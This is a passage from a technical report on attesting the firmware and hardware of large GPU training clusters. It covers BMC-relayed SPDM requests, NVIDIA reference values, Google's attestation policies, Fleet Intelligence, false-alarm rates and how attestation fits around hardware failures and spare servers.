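| TPM | The operating system's boot loaders and some UEFI settings | TPM quote |

Components inside a server use the SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) standard to authenticate themselves and report measurements. No single key signs for the whole tray, so a verifier needs six separate signed statements to attest it.

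The evidence includes the root of trust's measurement of the CPU's UEFI firmware image in storage and the measurements that this firmware sends to the TPM as it runs. If an attacker replaced the image with one that sent false hashes to the TPM, the TPM's quote could look correct, but the root of trust's measurement should show that the image had changed.

Each component with an external root of trust has two storage chips for its firmware. The root of trust reports on both chips and on the two internal regions that hold its own firmware, so an attacker can't hide altered firmware in the copy that isn't in use. NVIDIA's reference files give the same value for both copies, so a half-finished update also causes a mismatch.

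The certificates for all six keys lead back to NVIDIA. NVIDIA installs the TPM's signing key before delivery. The key's certificate chain runs from the company's identity root through an intermediate certificate for TPMs and another for the factory to the key itself (NVIDIA, 2026). The TPM also has an endorsement key, which can only decrypt and is certified by the TPM's manufacturer. A verifier can confirm that it is dealing with a particular TPM by using the endorsement key to encrypt a secret that only that chip can recover.

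### One request through the BMC

The GPU procedure in the previous section is in-band, meaning the request passes through the operating system and the driver. The switch tray also supports out-of-band requests, which go through the BMC and its own network port. They use Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. To check a switch chip, the verifier and the tray follow these steps.

1. The verifier logs in to the BMC's Redfish server and asks for the list of components that support attestation. The BMC returns five names, one for each external root of trust.
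2. The verifier requests the certificate chain for the switch chip's root of trust.
3. It generates a nonce and sends it in a request for signed measurements. The request also specifies which certificate chain to use and which measurements to return, normally all of them.
4. The BMC opens a task and passes the request, including the nonce, to the root of trust over SPDM.
5. The root of trust signs the measurements together with the nonce and returns them to the BMC.
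6. The verifier polls the task until it finishes, then downloads the signed block of data.
7. The verifier checks the certificates, signature and nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values.

The BMC can relay the switch chip's security evidence, even though earlier sections described it as an attractive target for intruders, because it doesn't have the chip's private key. If the BMC changes one bit of the measurements, the signature check will fail, and if it sends last week's report, the nonce won't match. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023), the Open Compute Project's specification, describes the same arrangement for other parts of a server. For example, a component that connects a storage drive to the server may pass on the drive's evidence without being responsible for whether the drive is trustworthy.

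A compromised BMC can still withhold a report or leave a task running forever. It also produces the list of components in the first step, so it can omit one. The verifier therefore needs its own list of the parts each machine should have (the subject of the next section) and must treat a missing report as a failure.

Misrouting is harder to notice because both switch chips normally run the same firmware and NVIDIA publishes only one set of reference values for the two. If the BMC sends both requests to the first chip, two valid reports come back with the right nonces and measurements, and the verifier gets no information about the second chip. Only the key in the certificate shows the error, so the verifier should compare each key with the one on record for that position, or at least reject a set of reports in which the same key appears twice.

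The verifier must also choose the nonce itself. Users can request the same measurements through the switch's own command-line tool, where the nonce is optional. If the user omits it, the BMC generates one. A compromised BMC could then reuse the nonce from an old report and return that report. This default also suggests that the tool's requests pass through the BMC, so they may not provide an independent check on it.

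The BMC can't supply TPM quotes, so the verifier has to request them from the switch's operating system over a separate management network. A full check of one tray therefore requires access to two networks and two sets of login details.

The BMC can remain untrusted only if another machine does the verifying. Palmer and colleagues also allow the verifier to run inside the server, on the main processor or a trusted BMC, which is faster. At power-up, the server can hold its main data connections in reset, query each device over a side channel, and connect only the devices that pass. The specification recommends that devices be able to report their capabilities within 15 seconds of receiving power. With this local check, a bad network card would never get access to the server's memory, whereas a remote verifier may find the problem only after the card has started working. But anyone who controls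 a BMC that acts as the verifier can report that every device passed. An operator could use the local check to keep bad devices out and still send the signed evidence to a remote verifier for the final decision.

### Network cards and data processing units

The network cards that carry training traffic between servers can often read and write GPU memory directly, so altered firmware on a card could copy or corrupt a model without changing any GPU's firmware. NVIDIA supports SPDM attestation on its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards and on its BlueField-3 data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a network card with its own general-purpose processor and operating system.

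The BlueField needs two checks because it contains its own BMC. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* lists one root of trust for the card's processor and network functions and another for its BMC. Attestation requests work as they do on the switch tray, and each request adds an entry to the card's event log. An operator can compare these entries with the verifier's records to find requests the verifier did not send, which would be worth investigating.

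NVIDIA also lets customers install their own certificate chains on the ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3, which suits an operator with its own certificate service. On the BlueField-3, however, the Redfish request works only with the slot that holds NVIDIA's chain. The operator would have to retrieve its own chain another way or keep a list of the device keys it has approved.

The reference values for these devices come in the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) format, which the IETF is still developing. A CoRIM file contains one or more modules, each with the expected values for one type of device or component. NVIDIA's files follow the sixth draft of the format and may change once the standard is final, according to its *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, so an operator that writes its own verifier should expect to revise it.

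The files cover most of what a card reports. For the ConnectX-9, the CoRIM file includes 16 of the 20 records in use in NVIDIA's table. These 16 cover the firmware, its configuration and version numbers, the type of card, and the status of debug tokens, which are permissions for troubleshooting. The expected status is that nobody has applied a token since the last reset, so a card that a technician has just debugged should fail the comparison until someone resets it.

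Two of the four missing records are hashes of the card's hardware configuration, one of which is specific to the individual card. NVIDIA can't publish a single reference value for a hash that differs from card to card, and it tells verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. An operator could instead record both hashes on delivery and check for later changes, after testing whether ordinary restarts and updates change them. A third missing record gives the oldest firmware security version that the card will accept. It is worth adding to the operator's own policy because it shows whether someone could put an old, vulnerable release back on the card.

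For the switch tray, NVIDIA supplies one CoRIM file with each of three firmware update packages. The BMC package always includes FPGA firmware, and its CoRIM file lists the values for both, so NVIDIA tells operators to update the two together. If a tray has release 1 of both and a technician updates only the BMC to release 2, the tray fails attestation against either release's file, although all its firmware is genuine. The old file doesn't match the BMC, and the new file doesn't match the FPGA. Updating the BMC alone is enough only when the old and new packages contain the same FPGA firmware.

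The two switch chips cause a similar false alarm. They share one set of reference values, but one chip may be updated before the other, and a verifier that runs between the two updates will report a mismatch. Operators can avoid this by pausing attestation of a tray during an update and checking every component before the tray returns to service.

### What Vera Rubin adds

Vera Rubin extends confidential computing from single devices to a rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's earlier Hopper generation had a mode called Protected PCIe that placed eight GPUs and four switches inside one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's attestation software for that mode checked the switches as well as the GPUs.

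According to NVIDIA's technical description of the platform, the protected area in a Vera Rubin rack covers the CPUs, the GPUs and the connections between them. The hardware encrypts traffic between CPUs and GPUs, between GPUs, and to other devices such as network cards. NVIDIA lists confidential computing as a feature of the Vera CPU but not of its predecessor, Grace, so on a GB200, which uses Grace, the evidence about the host has to come from the TPM and the external roots of trust.

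NVIDIA says customers can verify that the rack's CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload match reference measurements that it supplies. Checking the drivers would close the gap described at the start of this section. NVIDIA doesn't explain in this description how the check works, but the most likely method is to measure the confidential virtual machine in which the driver runs. The claim is harder to take literally for the workload. NVIDIA can publish the correct hash of its own driver, but the operator would have to supply the hash of its training program, because only the operator knows it.

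The platform can also cache attestation results and run without an outside connection. This should help clusters on closed networks, where the revocation check from the previous section is awkward, but the operator still has to decide how old a cached result it will accept.

On the GB200 tray, a separate chip signs for the firmware of each NVLink switch. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* lists the measurements for the Vera Rubin generation's switch chip, including two firmware identifiers that should match the chip's own certificates. This suggests that the root of trust is now inside the switch chip, so an attacker can't tamper with wires between separate chips. Unlike the ConnectX-9's file, the switch chip's CoRIM file also includes a hash of the general hardware configuration.

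An operator that trains in ordinary mode would not get the encrypted, rack-wide protected area, but it would still have the reports from individual devices. NVIDIA is extending those reports too. In the abstract of a talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) mention out-of-band attestation and fleet monitoring as new uses of methods that the company first developed for confidential computing.

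### The composition problem

Suppose a verifier contacts server 1,207 in the example cluster and receives eight GPU reports, a TPM quote, and reports from the BMC and the network cards. Every signature is valid, every nonce is correct and every measurement matches. These results show that the devices exist and that the verifier's requests reached them, but not that they are all in server 1,207. One of the GPUs could be in the next rack if software forwarded the request to it. The measurements can't rule this out, because reference values describe a type of device and NVIDIA deliberately leaves serial numbers out of them.

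Nertney and Gilson list binding separate components into one trusted system among the difficulties NVIDIA has encountered. A later section covers the attacks that are possible without this binding.

One approach is to combine the evidence into one report. *Composite Enclaves* (2020), which covers protected programs that run across several devices, requires the attestation to reflect every device and suggests a long report with all their measurements. *CCxTrust* (2024) merges the measurements from a TPM and from the processor's confidential-computing hardware into one report, which the verifier obtains with a single call. A combined report makes it harder to overlook a part, but some component has to assemble it, and the verifier must trust that component to identify the attached devices correctly.

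*PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a direct test of whether two pieces of evidence come from the same machine. Two programs in protected areas of the processor each derive a key from a secret specific to the machine they run on. The first program encrypts the verifier's nonce with its key, and the second tries to decrypt it. The keys match only if both programs are on the same machine, so decryption fails if an attacker has forwarded the request to another genuine machine. The test requires both programs to have access to the same secret, but a GPU, a TPM and a network card are separate chips that each have their own.

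Encrypted connections can bind separate chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the purpose of GPU attestation in confidential mode as proving that the virtual machine is communicating with a genuine GPU. If the virtual machine also passes attestation and includes the GPU's public key in its own signed evidence, a verifier can tell which GPU the virtual machine is connected to. This doesn't prove that the two are in the same server, but for a training run, which GPU receives the work matters more than where that GPU is. Vera Rubin's encrypted links could in principle extend this kind of evidence to a whole rack.

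A certificate for a complete tray would be another solution. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* provides downloadable certificates from a separate "Platform Identity" authority for Vera Rubin switch trays, but it doesn't specify whether they tie a tray to the particular chips inside it.

An operator in ordinary mode can use a simpler method, which is to attest all the devices in a new server while it is connected only to the verifier, so that nothing can forward a request elsewhere. The keys that sign the responses must then belong to devices in that server, and the operator can record them as a set. Later checks show whether the same devices still respond, but not whether someone has moved one and is forwarding requests to it. The operator also has to update the set after every repair. In a Vera Rubin rack, technicians can replace whole compute and switch trays without stopping jobs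 on the rest of the rack, so the correct set of keys can change during a training run.

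## Checking tens of thousands of devices before and during a run

The example cluster has 4,096 servers, too many for an engineer to check by hand. Software has to store a list of what each server should contain, collect the server's evidence, compare it with the list, and determine what happens if the server fails. Google and NVIDIA have both published systems for this. Google's system controls which machines in its own data centres may run jobs, while NVIDIA's service monitors GPUs that other companies own or rent and reports the results.

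### Google's attestation policies

In the conference talk *Platform Integrity Attestation at Scale*, Andersen (2021) said the main goals of Google's design were to recover from firmware flaws across a whole fleet and to reuse the same engineering work for many types of hardware. The most detailed account is Google's document on disaggregated machines (machines with several separate roots of trust), which, as of August 2026, had last been updated in May 2024. Google warns that its systems may change, so some details may be out of date.

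Each machine has its own attestation policy, with one entry for each root of trust that takes measurements. A machine might have one entry for the main processor and another for a network card. Each entry contains the following items.

| Item | Use |
|---|---|
| Root certificate | Checking the certificate chain behind the signature |
| Unique hardware identity | Confirming that this particular chip replied |
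| Firmware identity | Confirming which firmware the root of trust itself runs |
| Expected measurements for each stage of start-up | Comparing with the measurements in the signed reply |
| Name of the root of trust | Identifying it within the machine |
| Physical location in the machine | Telling the automated repair system where the part is |

The unique hardware identities supply the operator's own list of expected devices, which the manufacturer's reference values can't provide.

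Google's management software generates the policies. When someone assembles or repairs a machine, the software creates a model of the hardware that should now be in it. It combines this model with a list of the programs assigned to the machine and the root of trust that should measure each one. It then signs the resulting policy and stores it on the machine.

Each machine stores the policy used to check it, but a compromised machine can't alter the policy without breaking the signature. Presenting another machine's policy wouldn't help either, because that policy lists different chips. The remaining danger is an old policy for the same machine. Suppose a technician replaces a network card that has vulnerable firmware. The old policy still lists that card, so anyone who put the card back and restored the old policy could pass the check. Google therefore revokes the old policy, by its serial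 number, whenever the intended hardware or software changes.

Google stores the policy on the machine so that a central database outage can't prevent jobs from starting on good machines. The verifier has to contact the machine anyway, so it can fetch the policy at the same time.

Google distributes the keys and revocation lists in advance for the same reason, so a verifier has everything it needs on its own disk. The public keys for checking policies are part of the operating system image on every machine. The list of revoked policies arrives separately, through a system that Google also uses for other credentials and that can send urgent updates during an incident.

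The drawback is a delay in revocation. If Google revokes a policy at 10:00 and the new list reaches a verifier at 10:20, that verifier will accept the old policy for 20 minutes. The delay is probably worth accepting for most operators, since an attacker would have to act within it, whereas an outage of a central database would affect everyone.

### Withholding work until a machine passes

Google attests machines at several points, one of which is just before the scheduler gives a machine work. The check runs as follows.

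1. The verifier fetches the machine's policy and checks its signature against the stored keys and its serial number against the revocation list.
2. It sends each root of trust a request with a nonce, through the BMC or a similar component.
3. It confirms that each reply comes from the chip named in the policy, and that the firmware and measurements are the expected ones.
4. If everything matches, the machine receives short-lived credentials and the scheduler can give it the job.

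The credentials add a second barrier. Google requires them for any meaningful work that involves other services on its network, so a machine that received a job by mistake still could not do much with it.

A companion document from Google, also last updated in May 2024, describes an earlier check, made when a machine starts. Every production machine has a private key and certificate that it uses to identify itself to other machines. Google encrypts the private key so that the machine's Titan chip will release it only if the machine has started the intended software. Machines check each other's certificates before they exchange traffic, so a machine that starts the wrong kernel can't join its cluster, even if no verifier contacts it. Google calls this implicit attestation. When a kernel turns out to have a security flaw, Google issues new keys that only the corrected kernel can unlock and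 revokes the old ones.

An attacker with physical access might intercept the decrypted key on the wiring between Titan and the main processor, which is also a weak point in Titan's firmware checks.

A training cluster can copy most of this design, but credentials may be less effective once a job is running. An operator could require them for access to training data and checkpoint storage, but GPUs in a running job exchange most of their data directly with each other, and that traffic may not depend on the credentials. The scheduler must therefore also be able to remove a server from a running job.

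NVIDIA's command-line tool provides some of the parts for such a gate. It accepts the operator's own policy and returns a numeric exit code that a scheduler can use to decide whether to start a job. The GPU server may be compromised, so it shouldn't make that decision itself. The tool can save evidence to a file and verify a saved file, which lets a separate machine choose the nonce, receive the file and decide.

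### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In May 2026 NVIDIA announced that Fleet Intelligence was generally available and free for owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reported that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs by November 2026, and that NVIDIA would use it to collect location information from some cloud providers outside the US.

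The operator installs an agent, a small monitoring program, on each GPU server. The agent sends temperatures, power use, errors and other data to NVIDIA's cloud service. For attestation, it also obtains signed evidence from each GPU and sends it to NVIDIA's verification service, which returns a pass or fail result. NVIDIA's *Usage*, a guide to the agent's commands, states that enrolment gives the agent an address for nonces. This suggests that NVIDIA's service chooses the nonce, as it should.

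The agent attests the GPUs every 24 hours by default. NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives five minutes as the shortest interval and describes a setting that turns attestation off. Anyone with administrator access to a server can change that setting.

Fleet Intelligence and Google's design differ most in how much they depend on the hardware vendor. Google designed Titan, writes the policies and runs the verifiers. A Fleet Intelligence customer relies on NVIDIA for the GPU's key, the reference values, the verification and the record of the result. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the research organisation MITRE and two companies, distinguishes between trusting a vendor's chips and trusting a service the vendor runs. It doesn't rank one above the other, but it calls for every system to disclose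 which kind of trust it requires.

During an outage, Google's verifiers can continue with their local files, although they may miss recent revocations. If NVIDIA's verification service were unavailable, Fleet Intelligence would have no new results to report, but jobs would continue because it doesn't control them. If an operator made its scheduler wait for NVIDIA's result, however, an hour's outage at the start of a run could leave 32,768 GPUs idle. Intel offers a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs, but this only partly solves the problem because it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. The Fleet Intelligence agent has an offline mode that writes monitoring data to files, which helps with record-keeping but doesn't replace remote verification.

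Fleet Intelligence also gives NVIDIA a lot of information about the cluster. NVIDIA states that its verification service collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. The monitoring data also shows how heavily the GPUs are being used. Together, this information could reveal the size of a cluster and when a large training run started, which an AI company may regard as confidential. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the service keeps a customer's data for 365 days by default, though the customer can change this. The agent's source code is public, so an operator can at least check what it sends.

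When a machine fails a check, Google withholds jobs from it and tries to repair it. Fleet Intelligence displays the integrity result on the machine's status page and can send alerts by email, through Slack or to another program. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can't disable GPUs or change their behaviour. NVIDIA presents this as reassurance that it is not a kill switch. An operator that wants to block jobs after a failed check has to connect the results to its own scheduler. It shouldn't rely on the overall health label for this, because the user guide lists security alerts among the non-critical alerts that a machine labelled healthy can have.

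Fleet Intelligence also checks less than a Google policy does, because it compares GPUs only with NVIDIA's reference values. The operator can download the inventory as a spreadsheet and could compare it each day with its own list of expected devices.

### The verification load

One complete check of the example cluster involves 32,768 reports. With 64 measurement records per report, the verifier makes 2,097,152 comparisons. It also checks 196,608 signatures, six per GPU: one on the report and one on each of its five certificates. Checking the reference files adds almost no work because the verifier does it only once per firmware release. Revocation checks add at most five requests per GPU.

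| Task | Number | Time for each | Total if done one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a measurement | 2,097,152 | 1 microsecond (assumed) | 2 seconds |
| Checking a signature | 196,608 | 1 millisecond (assumed) | 3.3 minutes |
| Requesting a certificate's status | Up to 163,840 | 50 milliseconds (assumed) | 2.3 hours |
| Complete attestation of one GPU | 32,768 | 1.16 seconds (measured) | 10.6 hours |

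The measured time is the mean of 100 attestations reported in *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on protecting AI workloads with confidential computing. It covers an Intel processor's confidential virtual machine as well as an H200 GPU, so the GPU alone may take less. But the verifier ran on the same server to avoid network delays, and it skipped some of the GPU's measurements because it didn't recognise them. The measured time includes the verifier's work, so adding the totals in the table's rows would count that work twice.

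The 10.6 hours come from waiting for one GPU after another, not from checking signatures. Even if each signature check took ten times as long as assumed, a 32-core machine would finish them all in about a minute. The operator can shorten the wait by contacting many servers at the same time. If all 4,096 servers worked in parallel and each attested its eight GPUs in turn, attesting the whole cluster would take about nine seconds.

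The operator can't speed up NVIDIA's revocation service in the same way. With 100 requests in progress at once, the status checks would take about 82 seconds, but NVIDIA would have to handle 2,000 requests per second. Many GPUs share the certificates nearest the root, so a verifier that checked those only once would need fewer requests. NVIDIA says that its verification service can support data centres with "thousands of GPUs" without slowing down, which doesn't clearly cover tens of thousands at once. An operator that plans to check every GPU just before a run should ask NVIDIA about its limits.

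An operator could also spread out the work. Checking 32,768 GPUs once a day means checking one every 2.6 seconds, which both the verifier and NVIDIA's service should be able to handle. An operator with its own verifier could check the certificates' status during the day before a run, then check only fresh reports just before the start, which requires no outside service. However, it might miss a revocation from the last few hours.

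The operator should also measure whether attestation slows down a GPU that is busy training. All ranks in a conventional job wait for the slowest one, so a short pause on one GPU can delay all the others.

### False alarms

Suppose a sound GPU fails one check in 10,000, perhaps because a request times out. This rate is an assumption, but it would be respectable for a single machine. In a cluster with n GPUs and a false alarm rate p, the expected number of false alarms per round is np, and the probability that every GPU passes is

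(1 − p)^n

With n = 32,768 and p = 0.0001, each daily check produces about 3.3 false alarms on average, and all the GPUs pass on only about 4% of days. Over the 90-day run, the operator would see about 295 false alarms and only three or four days without one. If someone tampered with one GPU during the run, the resulting alarm would be one among nearly 300. To have no false alarms on 99% of days, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 3.3 million per GPU check.

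The effect of false alarms depends on how the operator responds. Spina and colleagues recommend treating a whole machine as failed if any of its GPUs fails. Under that rule, 3.3 false alarms would take about 26 GPUs out of service each day, which a cluster with a few spare servers could absorb. Stopping the job is far more disruptive. With a checkpoint about every 33 minutes, an unplanned stop loses almost 17 minutes of work on average, so stopping for every false alarm would waste about 55 minutes a day, or nearly 4% of the run, before counting the time to restart.

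Repeating the check removes most random failures. If failures are independent, the probability of two in a row is one in 100 million, and the example cluster would have such a false alarm about once in eight years of daily checks. But many failures are not random. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* describes a case where the verifier can't find reference values for a driver or VBIOS release, perhaps because confidential computing doesn't support that release. The check will then fail every time until someone changes the release or supplies the values.

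The operator should therefore respond according to the type of failure. It can repeat a check that timed out. It should investigate a wrong measurement even if the next report is correct, since firmware hashes shouldn't change by chance, and keep the first report as evidence. For a revoked GPU certificate, NVIDIA's guide recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. In a running job, the operator can often wait for the next checkpoint before replacing a suspect GPU. Waiting avoids losing work on the other 32,767, but up to 100 more steps will include the suspect GPU's results, so the operator must decide whether it can accept them.

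Failures also come in groups. Faulty software rollouts cause most of those at Google, and the company uses attestation to limit the damage. If failures rise as an update spreads, Google's systems automatically stop the rollout and alert engineers. Reinstalling the software fixes some of the affected machines. For the others, the engineers withdraw the update or release a corrected one. No affected machine runs customers' jobs again until it passes attestation.

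In the example cluster, an operator might update 64 servers at a time. If 20 servers in the third batch failed attestation, an automatic stop would leave 192 servers to examine instead of 4,096. The engineers might then dismiss every failure as part of the known bug, including one caused by an attacker who took advantage of the confusion. Comparing the failed servers' measurements would help, because servers with the same faulty update should report the same wrong hashes, and any server with a different wrong hash needs its own explanation.

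### The gap between check and use

A server can change after it passes a check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Spina and colleagues criticise current cloud practice for mostly verifying a workload when it starts and assuming that nothing changes afterwards. They point out that the workload could later load unauthorised code or be compromised by a rootkit, malicious software that hides in the kernel.

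How quickly a check becomes outdated depends on what it measured. A GPU's firmware measurements should remain accurate until its next reset, as long as the hardware protection for loaded firmware holds. A second report from the same GPU will normally contain the same firmware hashes, but it shows that the GPU is still reachable and hasn't restarted with different firmware, and it may reveal a changed configuration.

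The server's kernel is much easier to change in memory, and requesting the boot measurements again would not reveal such a change, so the verifier needs new measurements of the running system.

Spina and colleagues propose several kernel measurements. One is a hash of the kernel's table of system calls, the functions through which programs request services from the kernel, since rootkits often redirect entries in this table. Another is a list of loaded kernel modules, which the verifier compares with a list of permitted ones. These measurements can miss an attacker who uses Linux's tracing features to attach code to kernel functions, since this changes neither the table nor the list of modules. The framework also relies on confidential computing to protect the program that does the checking. Without that protection, an attacker who controls the kernel can probably make the program report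 anything.

The longer the interval between checks, the more training a lasting change can affect before the next check can detect it. The table compares NVIDIA's default and minimum intervals with the 60 seconds that Spina and colleagues suggest as a default for runtime measurements. The last row shows what a complete GPU attestation every minute would involve, though they don't propose one. The false-alarm figures again assume one failure in 10,000 checks.

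| Interval | Training steps between checks | GPU checks per second | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4,320 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 minutes | 15 | 109 | 944 |
| 60 seconds | 3 | 546 | 4,719 |

Even with checks every 60 seconds, the verifier would need only three to four processor cores, at the assumed speed, to handle about 3,300 signature checks per second. False alarms would be the main problem, so an operator that wants frequent checks first has to make the checks more reliable or automatically repeat those that fail.

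Short-lived changes are harder to catch. If an attacker alters a server for one hour at a random time and then restores it perfectly, a daily check has about a 4% chance of falling within that hour. An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid the check, so the operator should vary when checks run.

Checks at different moments detect different changes, as the next table shows for a long training run.

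| Time of check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Wrong firmware or a wrong kernel before the server joins the cluster | Anything that changes later |
| Start of the job | A wrong device, an incomplete update, or a server that has restarted with the wrong software since its last check | Changes during the run |
| On a schedule | A replaced device, an unexpected restart, and changes to the running kernel if the check includes new measurements of it | Changes that begin and end between two checks |
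| After a reset | Different firmware or configuration loaded at the restart | Changes before the reset that left no trace |

The check at the start of the job is the most valuable for the operator's records, because it covers every device at about the same time and the operator can still replace a bad one easily. A 90-day run also needs later checks. Spina and colleagues treat every restart as a new session that inherits no trust from the previous one, so the machine must pass a complete check again. They also want the verifier to accept requests for an immediate check, for example when a new security flaw becomes public.

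They also recommend that the system stop trusting a machine that sends no evidence for twice the normal interval. This would take ten minutes with checks every five minutes, but two days with daily checks. An operator that keeps the daily schedule should therefore use a separate, more frequent signal to detect when an agent has stopped. The health data that Fleet Intelligence sends every minute by default could serve this purpose, but it would not reveal that someone had turned off only attestation.

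### Collective attestation

Researchers have also proposed having the devices check one another, which is called collective or swarm attestation. *SEDA* (2015) was the first such scheme. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) describes the usual method, in which the devices form a tree. Each device checks the ones directly below it and passes a combined report up to the next level. If every device in the example cluster checked eight others, five levels would cover all 32,768, and the verifier would contact only the eight at the top. According to *SEDAT* (2021), SEDA can check a million devices in seconds.

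The schemes were designed for devices very different from AI accelerators. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 schemes published between 2015 and 2022. It describes networks of cheap devices with little memory or processing power, in settings such as medicine and robotics, and some of the schemes allow for devices that move around. There appears to be no public account of a data centre using such a scheme. Google's verifier contacts each machine's roots of trust separately, and Fleet Intelligence submits evidence from each server to a central service.

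A GPU cluster has little to gain from collective attestation, since one ordinary server can handle the signature checks. The operator could also lose useful evidence. Some schemes report only whether the whole group is healthy. Most schemes in the review can list individual devices, but a list of verdicts is still weaker evidence than 32,768 signed reports that the operator can store and recheck later. The GPUs would also need firmware to verify other GPUs, and a compromised device high in the tree might misreport the devices below it unless the scheme protected against this.

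Scheduled self-measurement is one idea from this research that could still be useful. In *ERASMUS* (2017), each device measures itself on a schedule, and the verifier collects the results later. *PADS* (2018) notes that this is meant to identify attackers who come and go between the verifier's visits. A server could similarly measure its kernel every minute and send the results once an hour, provided that an attacker couldn't edit the stored measurements. *ERASMUS* also staggers the schedule so that only a fraction of the devices are measuring themselves at any time. In a synchronised training job, however, staggered pauses might delay every rank repeatedly. If the measurements noticeably slow the servers, it may be better to run them all at once while the job saves a checkpoint.

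## Cooling faults, failures, repairs and replacements

During a 90-day run, servers fail, technicians swap parts and engineers update firmware. Any of these can make the operator's policy for a server or report on a GPU out of date. The amount of extra checking depends first on how often the hardware fails.

### Failure rates in large clusters

Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and they attribute 78% of them to hardware. Of the 678 unexpected interruptions they classify by cause, cooling systems and the GPUs' thermal parts caused only three. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips beside the processor, caused 155. Devices on PCIe, the standard connection between components in a server, caused 122. The next most common causes were timeouts in the communication software (61), faulty GPU arithmetic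 (50), software bugs (48) and server maintenance (42).

At Meta's rate, the example cluster's 4,096 servers would cause about 9.4 interruptions a day, or roughly 850 over the run. Hardware would account for about 660 of them.

Salpekar and colleagues give a much higher rate for a job on 100,000 GPUs, with one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If a server holds eight GPUs, the first figure implies only about 29 interruptions a day across 12,500 servers, or one every 50 minutes. They don't explain the difference. At the same rate per GPU as the 100,000-GPU job, the example cluster would have about 26 interruptions a day.

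Two smaller clusters also had higher rates than Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The AI company Reflection describes a training run on 6,144 GPUs in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The job had to recover 103 times in 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the software company Lablup, covers a South Korean cluster of 504 GPUs that had 17 failures in 55 days.

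| Cluster | Events | Per 1,000 GPUs per day | Example cluster at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 0.29 | 9.4 a day, 850 in 90 days |
| Reflection, 6,144 GPUs | 103 recoveries in 20.2 days | 0.83 | 27 a day, 2,450 in 90 days |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 failures in 55 days | 0.61 | 20 a day, 1,810 in 90 days |

These rates are only roughly comparable, because Reflection's recoveries include restarts after software problems and Lablup's rate is based on very few events. Reflection found that how often training was interrupted depended more on the cluster than on its training software, so an operator should measure its own rate before deciding how many spares to buy. The calculations below use Meta's rate, which is the lowest of the three.

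### Which events require a new attestation

Many interruptions leave the hardware unchanged. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, distinguish failures after which training can resume on the same GPUs from those that require a reset or repair. A memory error, for example, may end one program and make a few pages of memory unusable while the rest of the GPU still works. They cite a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and another, on 256 GPUs, in which it resolved 73%. The share in a new cluster could fall within or outside that range.

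The GPU driver reports faults with numbered XID codes, and *From Detection to Recovery* lists the usual response to each. That response largely determines which attestation evidence is out of date.

| Response | Example | What to attest again |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the training program | Contained memory error (XID 94) | Nothing extra, as the GPU's firmware has kept running |
| Reset the GPU | Fault in an NVLink connection (XID 145 or 149) | That GPU |
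| Restart the server | GPU no longer visible to the server (XID 79) | The server's boot measurements and all its devices |
| Replace a part | Fault that returns after a restart | The whole server, against a new policy |

A GPU reloads its firmware after a reset, so the scheduler should treat its last attestation report as out of date, even if the reset took only a few seconds and the GPU returned to the same rank.

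### Attesting spares in advance

*SIGMA* (2025) describes a Microsoft cluster of about 2,000 accelerators whose operator keeps spare servers so that jobs don't have to wait for repairs. By July 2025, an interrupted job resumed after about 10 minutes on average. Returning a faulty server to use took more than five hours, even assuming replacement hardware was available immediately.

Reserving spares for the job saves time in itself. Salpekar and colleagues found that requesting a replacement from Meta's general pool could take up to five minutes, a delay that standby GPUs largely avoided. Recovery at 98,000 GPUs still stalled the whole job for up to 10 minutes. Their new system cuts this to three minutes by rebuilding only the affected copy of the model while the other copies continue training.

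Every minute of delay in the example cluster wastes 546 GPU-hours. If attestation added one minute to each of the 850 recoveries, the cluster would lose about 464,000 GPU-hours, or 14 hours of the run.

At the speed used in the previous section, a server can attest its eight GPUs in about nine seconds. A spare that fails the check causes a longer delay. If it still has last month's firmware, for example, more than 32,000 GPUs sit idle while someone updates and restarts it or the scheduler starts again with a different spare. An operator that checks its spares every hour will find the old firmware when nobody is waiting for that server. Spares are not running training, so frequent checks do not slow it down.

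A spare could still change between its last hourly check and its assignment, so it should pass one more check as it joins the job. This nine-second check needn't add any delay, because it can run while the training software starts, which took 4.2 minutes of the 9.7-minute median recovery in Reflection's run. The job must not take its first step until the result arrives.

The number of spares depends mainly on how long repairs take. If λ servers fail per day and each is away for T days on average, the average number away at any time is

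N = λT

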